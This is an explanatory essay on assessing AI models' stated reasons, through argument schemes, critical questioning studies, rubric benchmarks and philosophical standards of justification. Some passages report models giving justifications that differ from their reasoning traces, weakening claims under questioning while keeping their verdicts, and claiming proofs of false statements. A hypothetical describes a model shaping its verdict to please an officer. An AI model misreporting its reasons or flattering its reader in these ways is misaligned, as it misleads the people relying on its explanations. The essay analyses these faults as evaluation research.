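Govier requires premises to be acceptable but not necessarily true. The forged laboratory report in the earlier drug example could be an acceptable premise without being true. Allen thinks a theory could require both truth and acceptability. Under such a theory, a good argument needs true premises, and an argument that is good for a particular audience also needs premises that the audience is justified in believing.

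### Schemes and their questions

Govier's conditions don't show an assessor where to look for missing grounds. Douglas Walton, who worked on this problem from the 1980s until his death in 2020, catalogued argument schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning. Each scheme has a standard set of critical questions that show where an argument of that type can fail.

The scheme called argument from consequences, in the version that Macagno and Walton give, runs as follows when the consequence is a bad one:

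1. If an agent performs an action, a certain outcome will occur.
2. The outcome is bad from the point of view of the agent's goals, and one should avoid bad outcomes by not causing them.
3. Therefore the agent should not perform the action.

Suppose a group asks the grant programme for 8,000 to open a repair workshop and has no matching funds. The model rejects the application, writing that the workshop would close when the grant ran out and the money would be wasted. The scheme has three critical questions.

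| Critical question | Put to the grant model |
|---|---|
| How likely is the outcome? | How likely is the workshop to close when the grant runs out? |
| What evidence supports the claim that it will occur, and is the evidence strong enough? | Does a lack of matching funds show that the workshop would close? |
| Should opposite consequences be taken into account? | Would a year of free repairs be worth 8,000 even if the workshop then closed? |

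The last question is the most difficult for this model, because the money might not be wasted even if the model is right that the workshop would close.

If the model's stated reason had instead been a rule against funding groups without matching funds, it would have been an argument from an established rule. An assessor would then ask whether the rule covers this applicant, whether another rule overrides it and whether the case is an exception, and might never ask about the chance of closure. The relevant objections therefore depend on the type of argument the model gave.

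Walton and Godden (2005) argue in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* that asking a critical question suspends an argument until its author gives a satisfactory answer. Someone asked whether there are other ways to reach her goal can simply reply that she can't think of any, and the questioner must then name one. New information can always overturn an argument of this kind, even after its author has answered every question. The questions also don't cover everything that could count against the conclusion. For example, the grant model might answer all three perfectly even though the programme had money left over and nobody else to give it to.

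Lumer (2022) thinks an approach built on the principles of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, would be better than this one. Macagno and Walton themselves warn that a single scheme cannot capture a real argument, which often combines several patterns and leaves some premises unstated.

### From dilemma to defence

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, combined Govier's conditions with Walton's questions to test language models. They took 200 dilemmas from the highly ambiguous part of MoralChoice, an existing collection of moral scenarios. MoralChoice offers two possible actions for each dilemma, but the researchers removed them so that models could answer in their own words. Each dilemma then went through four steps:

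1. The model reads the dilemma and gives a verdict. The researchers keep its reasoning trace and its justification as two separate texts, and put each through the remaining steps on its own.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the most prominent type of argument in the text. It chooses from thirteen of Walton's schemes, or from about 45 more if none of those fits. It then rewords the scheme's critical questions to suit the dilemma, without adding any facts.
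3. The model under test answers the questions. Its answers are its defence.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mark the defence separately. They agreed on whether a defence had failed about nine times in ten, and people settled the rest.

The test covered nine models. Seven have built-in reasoning traces, although GPT-5.4's was encrypted and only summaries were available for Claude and Gemini. The other two, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, have no built-in trace, so the researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning before answering.

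The study counts its results in cells, each containing one judge's marks for one defence. Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would make 7,200 cells. Of these, 400 were missing because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, and another 22 because of refusals and processing errors, which left 6,778.

Walton and Godden had in mind a conversation in which the questioner can respond by showing that an answer is inadequate. Here there is only one round, so the model faces no follow-up questions, but it also gets no feedback on what a judge found unsatisfactory and cannot correct it.

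### How the marks work

The judges give every answer three marks, one each for acceptability, relevance and grounds. They then give the whole defence four more marks. The first three are for whether it describes the scenario and the earlier arguments faithfully, whether its parts bear on the points they are meant to support, and whether it deals sufficiently with the questions. The fourth is for commitment stability, or whether the model holds a steady position from one answer to the next. The researchers report this mark separately and leave it out of the average scores and failure rates, because revising a position under questioning can be legitimate. A mark of 3 means that the defence fully meets the condition, 2 that it partly does and 1 that it doesn't. To calculate averages, the researchers convert these to 1, 0.5 and 0.

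Suppose the grant model is asked for evidence that the workshop would close, and it answers that the application lists no other income and that the group has never run a workshop. Both facts are in the application, so a judge gives 3 for acceptability. The group's inexperience is only loosely related to running out of money, so the judge gives 2 for relevance. But a year may be long enough to find members who will pay a fee, and nothing in the answer rules this out, so the judge gives 1 for grounds. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the marks are 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. The case still counts as a failure because the answer did not meet the condition for grounds. An answer with three marks of 2 would have the same average and would pass.

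A defence fails if any mark other than the one for stability is a 1. The total number of marks in the study implies that an average defence contained about six answers, so it had about twenty chances to fail.

A model could pass, though, while leaving every challenge unresolved. Henselmans and colleagues count a 2 as meeting Govier's condition, but they also describe it as the mark for a defence that engages with a challenge without resolving it. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never failed on the sufficiency of its whole defence, yet its average there was only about 0.55, so it must have received the middle mark roughly nine times in ten.

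### Where the defences failed

Across all the models, 18.2 per cent of cells failed.

| Model | Average score | Cells that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (justifications only) | 0.89 | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% |
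| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% |

Claude and DeepSeek have the same average, but Claude failed more than twelve times as often. An assessor who saw only the averages would think the two defended themselves equally well.

Claude and Llama account for 67.8 per cent of all the failures, and the failure rate for the other seven models together is just under 8 per cent. Llama's figure is also partly an artefact. Llama often didn't follow the instruction to mark where its answer began, so the software treated its whole response as reasoning, and the judges graded the resulting muddle along with the argument. The overall failure rate of 18.2 per cent therefore describes this group of models and shouldn't be read as typical.

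Most failures were in the grounds for individual answers or the sufficiency of the whole defence. Claude failed on overall sufficiency in 51.1 per cent of its cells and on grounds in 22.5 per cent. Llama failed more often on grounds (46.9 per cent) than on overall sufficiency (29.8 per cent). Failures of relevance were below half a per cent for every model. So the usual fault was the one in the fly example, where the premises are reasonable and relevant but not enough to support the conclusion.

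Near-perfect marks for relevance raise the overall averages, so a model that always stays on the subject can look better at defending itself than it is. The researchers conclude that every model scores comfortably above the midpoint of 0.5, which is true of the overall averages. But on the sufficiency of the whole defence, most models averaged between 0.5 and 0.6, and Claude, Llama and Mistral fell below 0.5.

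### Defending the trace and defending the justification

Over 3,182 paired comparisons, Henselmans and colleagues found that defences of a model's reasoning trace scored higher than defences of its justification on every condition except the relevance of individual answers, where nearly all the marks were already at the top. One might expect the justification to be easier to defend, because the model writes it for a reader.

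The gaps are small. For grounds, the difference was 0.027, equivalent to one extra mark on about one answer in nineteen. The trace scored higher in the pooled results and in each model's average, but not for every model on every condition. For example, GLM's justifications scored 0.55 for overall sufficiency and its traces 0.54. The abstract's claim that the trace did better "on every model and every Govier dimension" is therefore not quite true of the detailed scores.

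The two defences also weren't made under equal conditions. A model usually cannot see its own earlier trace, so the researchers pasted the trace back into the conversation before asking about it. A model defending its trace therefore had both texts in front of it, while a model defending its justification had only the justification. This matters because it is easier to answer questions about a decision with the working notes to hand.

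Traces were also typically one and a half to five times as long as the justifications, which gave the judges more material in which to find support. Against this, the researchers make the good point that GLM had the longest traces relative to its justifications but the smallest overall lead, while Claude's summarised reasoning was shorter than its justifications and still did better. They suggest that models writing for users tend to leave out the trade-offs and possible failures that earn marks for grounds. But they concede that the extra text in the conversation could explain the result. Pasting the justification into the conversation in the same way, with comparable framing, would show how much of the lead remains.

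The trace and the justification also used different types of argument on between about 20 and 42 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. The most common type in both was value-based practical reasoning, which supports an action on the grounds that it will achieve a goal and so promote some value. It made up about 72 per cent of traces and 67 per cent of justifications. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of traces and 16 per cent of justifications.

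Some of this disagreement may come from how the texts were classified. Value-based reasoning includes a premise about what the action will bring about, so it overlaps with argument from consequences. "Fund the workshop, because it will keep appliances out of landfill" could be either, depending on how heavily one weighs the unstated value. A single model chose one label for each text, and the study doesn't report how often the model would repeat its label for the same text. But random mislabelling wouldn't explain why the labels shifted towards consequences, since it should affect traces and justifications alike.

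Henselmans and colleagues call the shift "rhetorical recoding" and suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for readers. If so, a reader who sees only the justification will overestimate how much consequences mattered in the reasoning. The new reason may still be a good one, like the corrupt Chancellor's, but it is a poor predictor of the next decision. If the reason in the grant model's trace is that the programme should support self-reliant groups, but the reason in its justification is that the workshop will close, the applicants may get a guarantee against closure and be rejected again.

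### When a low mark may be a proper concession

Defences with low marks for grounds were about as long as those with high marks, with median lengths of 738 and 767 words, but they hedged more. Words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" appeared about 13 times per thousand words in the low-scoring defences and about 9 times in the rest. Phrases such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 27 per cent of the low-scoring defences and 19 per cent of the others.

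Such counts are rough, because "could" can describe an ability and "may" can express permission. The comparison also pools all the models. Claude wrote about half of the defences that failed on the whole-defence marks and used phrases of doubt twice as often as the other models, so part of the pattern may be Claude's style. Claude's style can't explain all of the gap in words like "might", because that gap is larger than the one between Claude and the other models.

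The judges gave the lowest stability mark, for contradicting or abandoning the original argument, in only 144 cells (2.1 per cent). Much more often, a model kept its claim but weakened it.

One objection is that a model is sometimes right to weaken a claim. Suppose the assessor asks how likely the workshop is to close, and the grant model answers that it might, though some groups do find other money. The evidence may support exactly that answer. If the judge then lowers the mark for grounds, a model that bluffs and says the workshop will certainly close could score higher than one that answers honestly.

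This could happen in two ways. The hedge may expose a real gap, because "it might close" supports a rejection less well than "it will close". The low mark is then a fair assessment of the original argument, even though the model has behaved well under questioning. Or the judge may penalise uncertain wording itself. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge model tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against expressions of confidence or doubt, and more strongly against doubt. Those judges are older than the ones Henselmans and colleagues used, so the bias may not carry over. One could check by rewriting some defences without the hedging words, keeping the content as close as possible, and having the same judges mark them again.

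The researchers' main reply is that a model could have given a conditional answer from the start, because they imposed no format on the verdict. Models lost marks when they added conditions only after the questions, usually without withdrawing anything. The researchers cite Walton and his colleague Erik Krabbe, who argued that someone who avoids commitment whenever a difficulty comes up makes the discussion pointless.

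This is partly right. The critical questions add no new facts, so if a model writes that closure "will" happen and then retreats to "might" when asked how likely it is, it had the same information both times. Most readers never ask follow-up questions, so they would have seen only the confident version. But a question can also draw attention to something a person had overlooked, which Walton and Godden give as one purpose of critical questions. A model that revises its view for that reason was too confident at first, but the revision isn't an evasion.

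Henselmans and colleagues go further than their evidence allows when they write that they observed evasion, "not principled concession". They acknowledge that the marks show only that a model narrowed its claim, not whether it was right to do so. They also searched the defences for explicit concessions such as "you're right" and "on reflection", but found none in 96.7 per cent of them and call the result inconclusive.

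They add that conceding a point counts as a failure only when a justification is addressed to nobody in particular, as it is in their test. When a decision affects someone who can accept or reject the justification, a concession can be a step towards agreement. They therefore want future tests to give the model a role and have it talk with the people its decision affects. In the workshop case, the applicants could say whether "it might close" answers their complaint, and could offer to reapply with a plan for the second year.

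An assessor can also check whether the verdict still follows after the concession. The grant model's weaker claim, that the workshop might close, could still justify the rejection if the programme has one grant left and another applicant has a comparable project with secure funding. The concession is then harmless, and the model should be able to explain this. If nothing else supports the rejection, an honest concession would lead the model to change its verdict or at least admit that the case is close. A model is being evasive, however polite its wording, if it weakens its reason each time someone questions it but repeats its verdict with the same confidence.

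### Good defences of opposite verdicts

Imagine a second model funds the workshop because a year of free repairs is worth 8,000 whether or not the workshop survives. It answers every critical question well, and so does a more careful version of the first model. Both defences could score highly, and the programme would still have to choose between them. Henselmans and colleagues designed their test so that a justification that weighs consequences and one that appeals to duties could do equally well. A high score therefore can't show which verdict is right.

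A high score for a model's grounds doesn't show that the model will stick to its verdict. The researchers report that the same models failed separate tests of whether their moral decisions were coherent. A high score also doesn't rule out that the model is simply good at arguing, since the judge may have been persuaded by a weak case. The researchers treat the generally high scores as evidence against the strongest version of the claim that models only imitate moral reasoning, but they also cite findings that leading systems are more persuasive than expert human debaters.

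The test is better justified in rejecting a defence that contradicts itself or depends on a false premise, since an assessor can object to either without knowing the right verdict. But the judges compare a defence only with the dilemma as written, so a model could defend funding the workshop on acceptable premises and receive full marks even if the workshop's application were forged.

The quality of a defence does not prove whether the output is good or bad. The grant model may fail to show that the workshop would close, and the programme may still be right to reject the workshop because the building it plans to use is unsafe. Questions about the model's stated reason would not have revealed the safety problem, because the model never gave that problem as a reason.

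## Comparing reasons with expert standards

An expert could have noticed that the model in the last example overlooked the unsafe building. Even before reading a justification, someone who has run a grant programme knows that an answer about a workshop should consider whether the premises are safe, whether the money will last and who else needs it. She can list these points and assign marks to each, and an assessor can then compare any justification with the list, which researchers call a rubric. In mathematics or software security, experts can often say exactly what an answer must prove or which line of code is at fault.

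### Two marks for one output

A schoolchild who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 26/64 into 2/4. A teacher who marks only the answers would have no reason, after seeing the first, to expect the mistake in the second.

An assessor should therefore mark the output and its stated reason separately. Suppose the marks for 100 outputs come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

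| | Good reason | Bad reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Incorrect output | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Of the system's 100 outputs, 80 are correct, but 20 of those 80, or 25 per cent, rest on a bad reason. Stating the denominator is important because the same 20 cases are 20 per cent of all outputs, and 35 per cent of all outputs have a bad reason when incorrect ones are included. In the five incorrect outputs with good reasons, a weightier consideration supported a different answer.

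In the 20 cases where the output is correct but badly supported, the stated reason does harm only when people act on it, by repairing the fault it describes or applying it to the next case.

### Right verdicts about the wrong bug

A report on a software vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, should tell a developer what to repair. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote on a vulnerable function. One instruction in the function could read past the end of a block of memory. The report attributed the vulnerability to a different instruction and described the use of the faulty one as "good practice". A developer who followed the report would probably have repaired the wrong line.

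To find out how common this is, the researchers took 114 known vulnerabilities, each with the code before and after the developers' fix. They gave these 228 samples to ten models with two prompts, one of which named the type of vulnerability to look for. GPT-5 then judged whether the cause each model stated matched a diagnosis that human experts had verified.

The models gave the right verdict in 2,394 of 4,560 outputs, but their reasoning was wrong in 725 of those (30.3 per cent). This share was 34.6 per cent with the basic prompt and 26.1 per cent when the prompt named the type of vulnerability.

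Part of this comes from the yes/no format. Half the samples were vulnerable, so random guessing would give the right verdict half the time, and the ten models together were right only 52.5 per cent of the time. Lucky guesses will usually come with wrong reasons, so a more accurate system might give wrong reasons for a much smaller share of its correct verdicts. Mistakes by the judge, GPT-5, matter less. In a sample of 400 outputs that people also checked, 9 per cent of the mismatches it reported were wrong, as were 1.5 per cent of the matches. If it erred at the same rates on correct verdicts, the true figure would be only a percentage point or two lower.

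Lu and colleagues also read the flawed reasoning in that sample and sorted the errors into twelve types.

| Where the reasoning failed | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Focus | Examining code unrelated to the flaw |
| Reading the code | Losing track of data; misjudging which paths the program can take; misreading the logic inside one function; misreading how functions or outside systems interact |
| Logic | Ignoring evidence against the conclusion; mistaking a superficial feature for the cause; starting from a false assumption; self-contradiction |
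| Generation | Inventing code that isn't there; building far-fetched attacks on weak clues; padding with generic remarks |

Every model's most common errors were misreadings of the code and faulty logic. Models also often ignored counter-evidence, such as a check elsewhere in the program that already blocked the attack, but they invented code less often. This pattern makes the errors harder for non-experts to catch, because they could spot a made-up variable name by searching for it but would need to understand the program to notice a missed check. Self-contradiction is the only type of error that a reader can detect from the justification alone.

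The researchers then tested whether models still gave correct reasons after changes to the code that shouldn't matter. They took 100 small test programs, removed comments and names that gave the flaw away, and rewrote the code without altering the flaw, for example by renaming variables or adding lines that never run. They scored reasoning on a scale where 100 means finding every flaw for the right reason without false alarms. The average score fell from 53.5 to 26.8 with the basic prompt and from 62.0 to 47.5 when the prompt named the type of vulnerability. Lu and colleagues report these drops as 26.7 and 14.5 per cent, but they are percentage points, so the first score fell by half.

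Unlike the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 improved slightly under the more specific prompt, apparently because it recognised that someone had disguised the code. The test programs were also artificial and much simpler than real software, so the size of the drop may differ in practice. But if a diagnosis disappears when a variable is renamed, it probably depended on the name, and a developer can't tell this from a single report.

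All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and they saw only the code and context the researchers supplied. In an exploratory test, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which can search the surrounding project, scored 78 and 81 for reasoning. The 30.3 per cent figure is therefore best taken as proof that accurate outputs can come with many bad reasons, rather than as an estimate for current tools.

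### Final answers and proofs

Mathematics tests used to rely mostly on final answers, which a program can mark. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a regularly updated collection of tests run by ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. MathArena separates final-answer problems from proofs, and human experts or official competition juries mark most of the proofs. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a jury of models marked the solutions first, and people then reviewed all of them.

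GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on that olympiad, which shows that a leading model can now write proofs that pass expert inspection. The average score across all of MathArena's tests rose from 45 to 84 per cent in a year. Six problems are too few to rank models, and the platform's researchers use their proof competitions only to track the field as a whole. They also had the jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition in Hungary mark a set of solutions without knowing that a model had written them, which rules out prejudice for or against machines.

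Models that do well in competitions can still write untrustworthy proofs. MathArena also gives models false statements adapted from recent research papers, and the models often claim to prove them. Every such proof must contain an error, however convincing it looks. An olympiad would rarely expose this weakness, because its problems usually ask for proofs of true statements. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that readers can miss the error because a single wrong claim in the middle can invalidate the proof even when every later step follows from the one before it.

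Experts also have to allow for proofs they didn't think of. The marking instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) use a scale from 0 to 7. Where a problem has a final answer, markers can accept only that answer, but they allow other routes to it. A prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) tells AI markers to put the validity of the reasoning first and treat the marking scheme as advisory, but it also orders them to follow the scheme. This conflict is hard to avoid because a scheme based on one solution gives marks for steps that a different valid proof may not need.

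### What a moral answer should mention

Moral dilemmas have no reference proof, and two good answers may reach opposite verdicts. Experts can still list what either answer should consider. Evaluators can use this list to find what the model left out, which they cannot do by asking critical questions about the model's own argument.

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write such lists for 1,000 scenarios. Some scenarios ask for advice about everyday life, while others put an AI system in charge of a decision, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each list. The criteria fall into five groups:

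- identifying the relevant considerations and assumptions (39 per cent of the criteria)
- explaining how the considerations interact (24 per cent)
- helping the person navigate the choice (16 per cent)
- setting out the reasoning clearly (13 per cent)
- avoiding illegal or harmful advice (8 per cent)

Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A response scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse.

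Chiu and colleagues found the moral reasoning of the leading models of 2025 lacking. Larger models weren't reliably better, and high scores in mathematics, coding or science didn't predict high scores in moral reasoning. Models also did better when they had to reason within some moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, than within others.

### A more favourable reading of the same data

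Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores reflect how the benchmark's questions were asked and marked. They first had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the philosophers had, instead of analysing it. An AI judge then checked whether the points in the human rubric also appeared in the model's. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of three leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the human rubrics' content, while the models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored 68.2 to 71.9.

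This is good evidence that a model may know about a point it omits from an answer, since anyone giving advice leaves things out. But the two tests differ in more than the task. The judge asked whether a rubric expressed the same underlying point, which looks like a looser standard than whether an answer fulfilled the criterion. The models' lists were also longer. In another sample from the study, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and Claude Opus 4.6 about 28, while the philosophers wrote 23. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86.2 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so either it knows as much about these dilemmas as the larger model or the test is too easy to separate them.

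Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers', a ratio of 2.26. Many of the models' extra points concern how to reason or frame an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Without this category, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The philosophers had slightly more points of their own about consequences and harms.

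In one dilemma, a music journalist is deciding whether to write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The human rubric and GPT-5.4's rubric each included points a careful person would want to know. Only the human rubric included the possibilities that the other band members are blameless and that another journalist would write the piece anyway. GPT-5.4's rubric added that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias him, and included a suggestion to consult an editor.

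Changing the marking criteria had the largest effect. The benchmark's experts were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would satisfy, without tying them to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 found that many criteria broke this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together they altered 44 per cent of 11,450 criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers stayed the same.

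The complaint about the original criteria is often fair. In a dilemma about refusing medication, one criterion required the answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice, which a thoughtful answer could easily omit. The new version requires the answer to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and consider the patient's reasons for hesitating, which almost any answer on the subject would do. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 under the new criteria, within a point or so of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

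Rewriting may also have removed requirements that tested reasoning. In a dilemma about retracting a research paper, a human criterion required the answer to consider the legal risks and explain how they affect the decision. The closest criterion in a model's rubric only required the answer to acknowledge the risks. One answer met the model's criterion but failed the human one. The stricter criterion is the better test of whether a reason supports an output.

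It is also uncertain how much rewriting was justified. Zhu and Lazar had three AI judges check a sample of criteria, and all three found that the human-written criteria broke the rule more often than the models' did. But the judges unanimously flagged only 23.8 per cent of the human criteria, while the strictest judge and its reviewer changed 44 per cent. Rewriting only the unanimously flagged criteria would presumably have raised the scores less.

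They also regret the lack of a human comparison, though the original benchmark contains a small one. Experts wrote reasoning of low, medium and high quality for 30 scenarios, to check that the rubrics could tell them apart. The experts' best reasoning scored about 0.53, and equally careful reasoning for the opposite conclusions scored 0.55. If these figures are on the same scale as the models' scores, the experts did worse than the models. The experts wrote only about 500 words each, so this doesn't show that models reason better, but it does make a score of 70 out of 100 a poor basis for calling the models deficient.

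The reanalysis therefore undermines the pessimistic conclusion more than it supports an optimistic one. It shows that models can name most of what philosophers think relevant, and that the original scores partly measured how closely a response matched one expert's line of thought. But models may still weigh these considerations badly, and Zhu and Lazar concede that their method can't test whether a recommendation fits the reasoning behind it. It would help to score the experts' deliberately poor reasoning under the rewritten criteria, because if it also scored near 90, the criteria would be too lenient to be useful.

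### Finding the facts that matter

Both sides of this dispute use dilemmas from which someone has already removed the unimportant details. In real life, the person who needs advice doesn't know which details are important. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which Lazar also co-wrote, tested whether models can identify the important ones.

In one experiment, six models and members of the public answered 12 published dilemmas. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a judgment and said what further information would help. Other members of the public saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task. Four of the six models beat the human answers at identifying relevant features, and none of the six did worse than the human answers on any task.

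A second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, in which the researchers had removed morally loaded words and buried the important facts among irrelevant details. Three of the models now did worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest gap and would win about 41 per cent of comparisons with the human answers on this measure. There were no significant differences in how well the systems attached reasons to the features they listed, or in how clearly they reached a conclusion.

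A model's stated reasons can be well argued but rest on irrelevant facts. Suppose the workshop's application mentions halfway down page six that the building has no fire exit. If a model misses this, a rubric written by someone who noticed it will show the omission. A test that asks "should the programme fund a workshop with no fire exit?" will not, because the question already gives the model that fact.

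The evidence is limited to 24 cases and models that are now old, and the human answers were the best of several for each case. Raters may also have reacted to style, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment, which could mean they had no advantage, or that untrained raters couldn't recognise one.

### Why elevated language proves little

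A model may defend rejecting the workshop by writing that "respect for the equal dignity of every applicant demands responsible stewardship of shared resources". The programme could put the same sentence in an acceptance letter, so it hardly supports either decision, even though it sounds more serious than "the workshop will probably close".

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of language in 13 models. They used Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in six stages, from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles. AI judges assigned a stage to more than 600 answers to six dilemmas, including whether to steal food and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. The judges placed 86 per cent of the answers in the two highest stages. The researchers put the figure for human adults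 at about 20 per cent.

The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Even an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 5.17. If nearly every answer to every dilemma scores close to the top, the scores can't be used to tell strong reasons from weak ones. Answers with denser wording and more complex sentences also tended to score higher, so the classification may partly reflect how the answers were written.

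Kasat and colleagues exaggerate when they call the answers "logically indistinguishable" across dilemmas. An answer about honesty and one about theft can both appeal to universal principles yet share no premises. The researchers also admit that the judges may have favoured the kind of language that companies train models to use.

They also report that some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that fit a lower stage. This does not by itself show an inconsistency, because the same choice can be justified at different stages. In Kohlberg's best-known case, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. He could steal it because he would miss her or because he thinks life matters more than property. It is more useful to ask whether the principle in the justification supports the choice at all, which an assessor can do by crossing out the grand words and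 checking what is left.

### Where rubrics go wrong

A rubric can also reward length, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore also report length-corrected scores. They multiply a model's average score by 1,000 and divide by its average number of characters, so a model that averages 2,000 characters has its score halved. This correction can favor short answers too much. Their scoring rule also gives credit for avoiding faults, so an answer that met no criteria would still get roughly 10 out of 100. A model that wrote only such answers, in 200 characters each, would have a corrected score of about 50.

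Rubrics also tend to reward mentioning a consideration more reliably than using it. *Notes on MoReBench*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, points out that the benchmark favours models that state each point explicitly. A brief answer that identifies the decisive issue may therefore score lower than one that lists every issue.

Adding up marks can make a serious fault look small. With about 23 criteria per scenario, a response loses roughly 6 points out of 100 for one "critically detrimental" fault, so an otherwise perfect answer that recommended something dangerous could still score about 94. Proof markers avoid this by putting validity first, since correct steps can't make up for a false one on which the proof depends. Similarly, a moral rubric could make certain faults an automatic fail.

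Rubric writers can test their rubric on answers they know to be bad. For the workshop, they might write an answer that mentions the fire exit, the workshop's finances, the value of free repairs and the other applicants, and then rejects the application "in light of these considerations". If this answer gets full marks, the rubric needs another criterion requiring answers to explain which consideration decided the case and why it outweighed the rest.

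## Finding out whether a reason holds only from one point of view

A rubric depends on the outlook of whoever wrote it. An expert who thinks grants should reward self-reliance will give marks for mentioning matching funds, while an expert who thinks grants should go where the need is greatest may not. A reason for rejecting the repair workshop could satisfy the first expert completely and give the second no cause to agree. So an assessor has to find out which readers would accept a reason, and whether the model would have given it to a different reader.

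### Taste, contested values and flattery

Calling a project "unexciting" only expresses a taste, which is no basis for refusing a grant. But if a woman asks a model to choose a poem for her own birthday, the model should base its choice on her taste, such as a liking for short lines and a dislike of rhyme.

The reason "Public money should go to groups that can support themselves" assumes a contested value. People can argue for this value, unlike a dislike of rhyme, but a thoughtful person may still reject it. The reason is acceptable if the programme has openly adopted the value, or if the reader holds it and wants advice on that basis. Otherwise the model should state the value and explain what would follow without it.

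A reason shaped to please the reader is harder to spot. Suppose one programme officer tells the model that repair workshops never last, and the model rejects an application for one because the workshop would close. Another officer says she loves such workshops, and the model approves the same application because free repairs would help the neighbourhood. Both reasons may be true and neither mentions the officer's opinion, so an assessor who saw only one of the answers would have no cause to suspect that it was shaped to please the officer.

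Adapting a reason to its reader can be acceptable. A doctor may tell one patient that quitting smoking will save him money and another that it will help her keep up with her grandchildren. Both statements are true and the advice is the same. Adapting a reason is a failure when the reader's opinion determines the output, or when the model leaves out an important consideration because the reader won't like it.

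### Kant's experiment on other people

Immanuel Kant drew a related distinction in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). If the grounds for a judgement are valid for everyone who has reason, he calls it a conviction. If they lie only in the particular character of the person judging, he calls it persuasion. Persuasion is an illusion, because the person mistakes private grounds for objective ones. He can tell other people what he thinks, but he can't give them grounds for thinking it too. (Kant's "persuasion" need not involve anyone persuading anyone else. The experiments below use the word in its ordinary sense.)

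The woman who likes short lines, for example, is under an illusion only when she takes her liking as proof that everyone should admire the poem. Gava, in *Kant on Conviction and Persuasion*, notes that Kant also seems to use "subjective" and "objective" sufficiency to characterise opinion, belief and knowledge, so he doesn't always use "subjective" to mark a fault.

Kant thought that people can't tell persuasion from conviction by examining their own minds. He proposed offering one's grounds to others to see whether they have the same effect on other people's reason. If people who differ in many ways all agree, we can presume that the grounds lie in the object. He thought this test could expose grounds that hold only for one person, but he didn't claim that it could produce conviction.

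### Reasons that the people affected could accept

A decision that affects other people also calls for what philosophers call public justification. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argues that citizens who use political power over one another on fundamental matters owe each other reasons that all of them could reasonably be expected to accept as free and equal. A religious doctrine doesn't meet this standard, even if it is true, because many reasonable citizens don't share it. Rawls was writing about constitutions and basic rights, so his standard applies to a grant programme only by analogy.

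T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) asks instead whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. The workshop's members could reasonably reject a principle that lets the programme refuse any project its assessor finds dull, because they would lose a great deal and others would gain very little. They would have a weaker case for rejecting a principle that requires some evidence that a project will last, because other applicants have an interest in the money not being wasted.

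Perhaps reasonable people share too few premises for this to work. Rawls held that careful people will keep disagreeing about religion and the good life, because the evidence is complicated and their experience leads them to weigh it differently. If each applicant can veto any reason that rests on a value she doesn't hold, the programme may have no reasons left.

Rawls replies that people can agree on which reasons are acceptable without agreeing on how much weight each deserves. The programme and the workshop may both accept that need and durability count, and still reach different verdicts. This answer preserves the standard but leaves many cases open, which some procedure, such as a vote, must settle.

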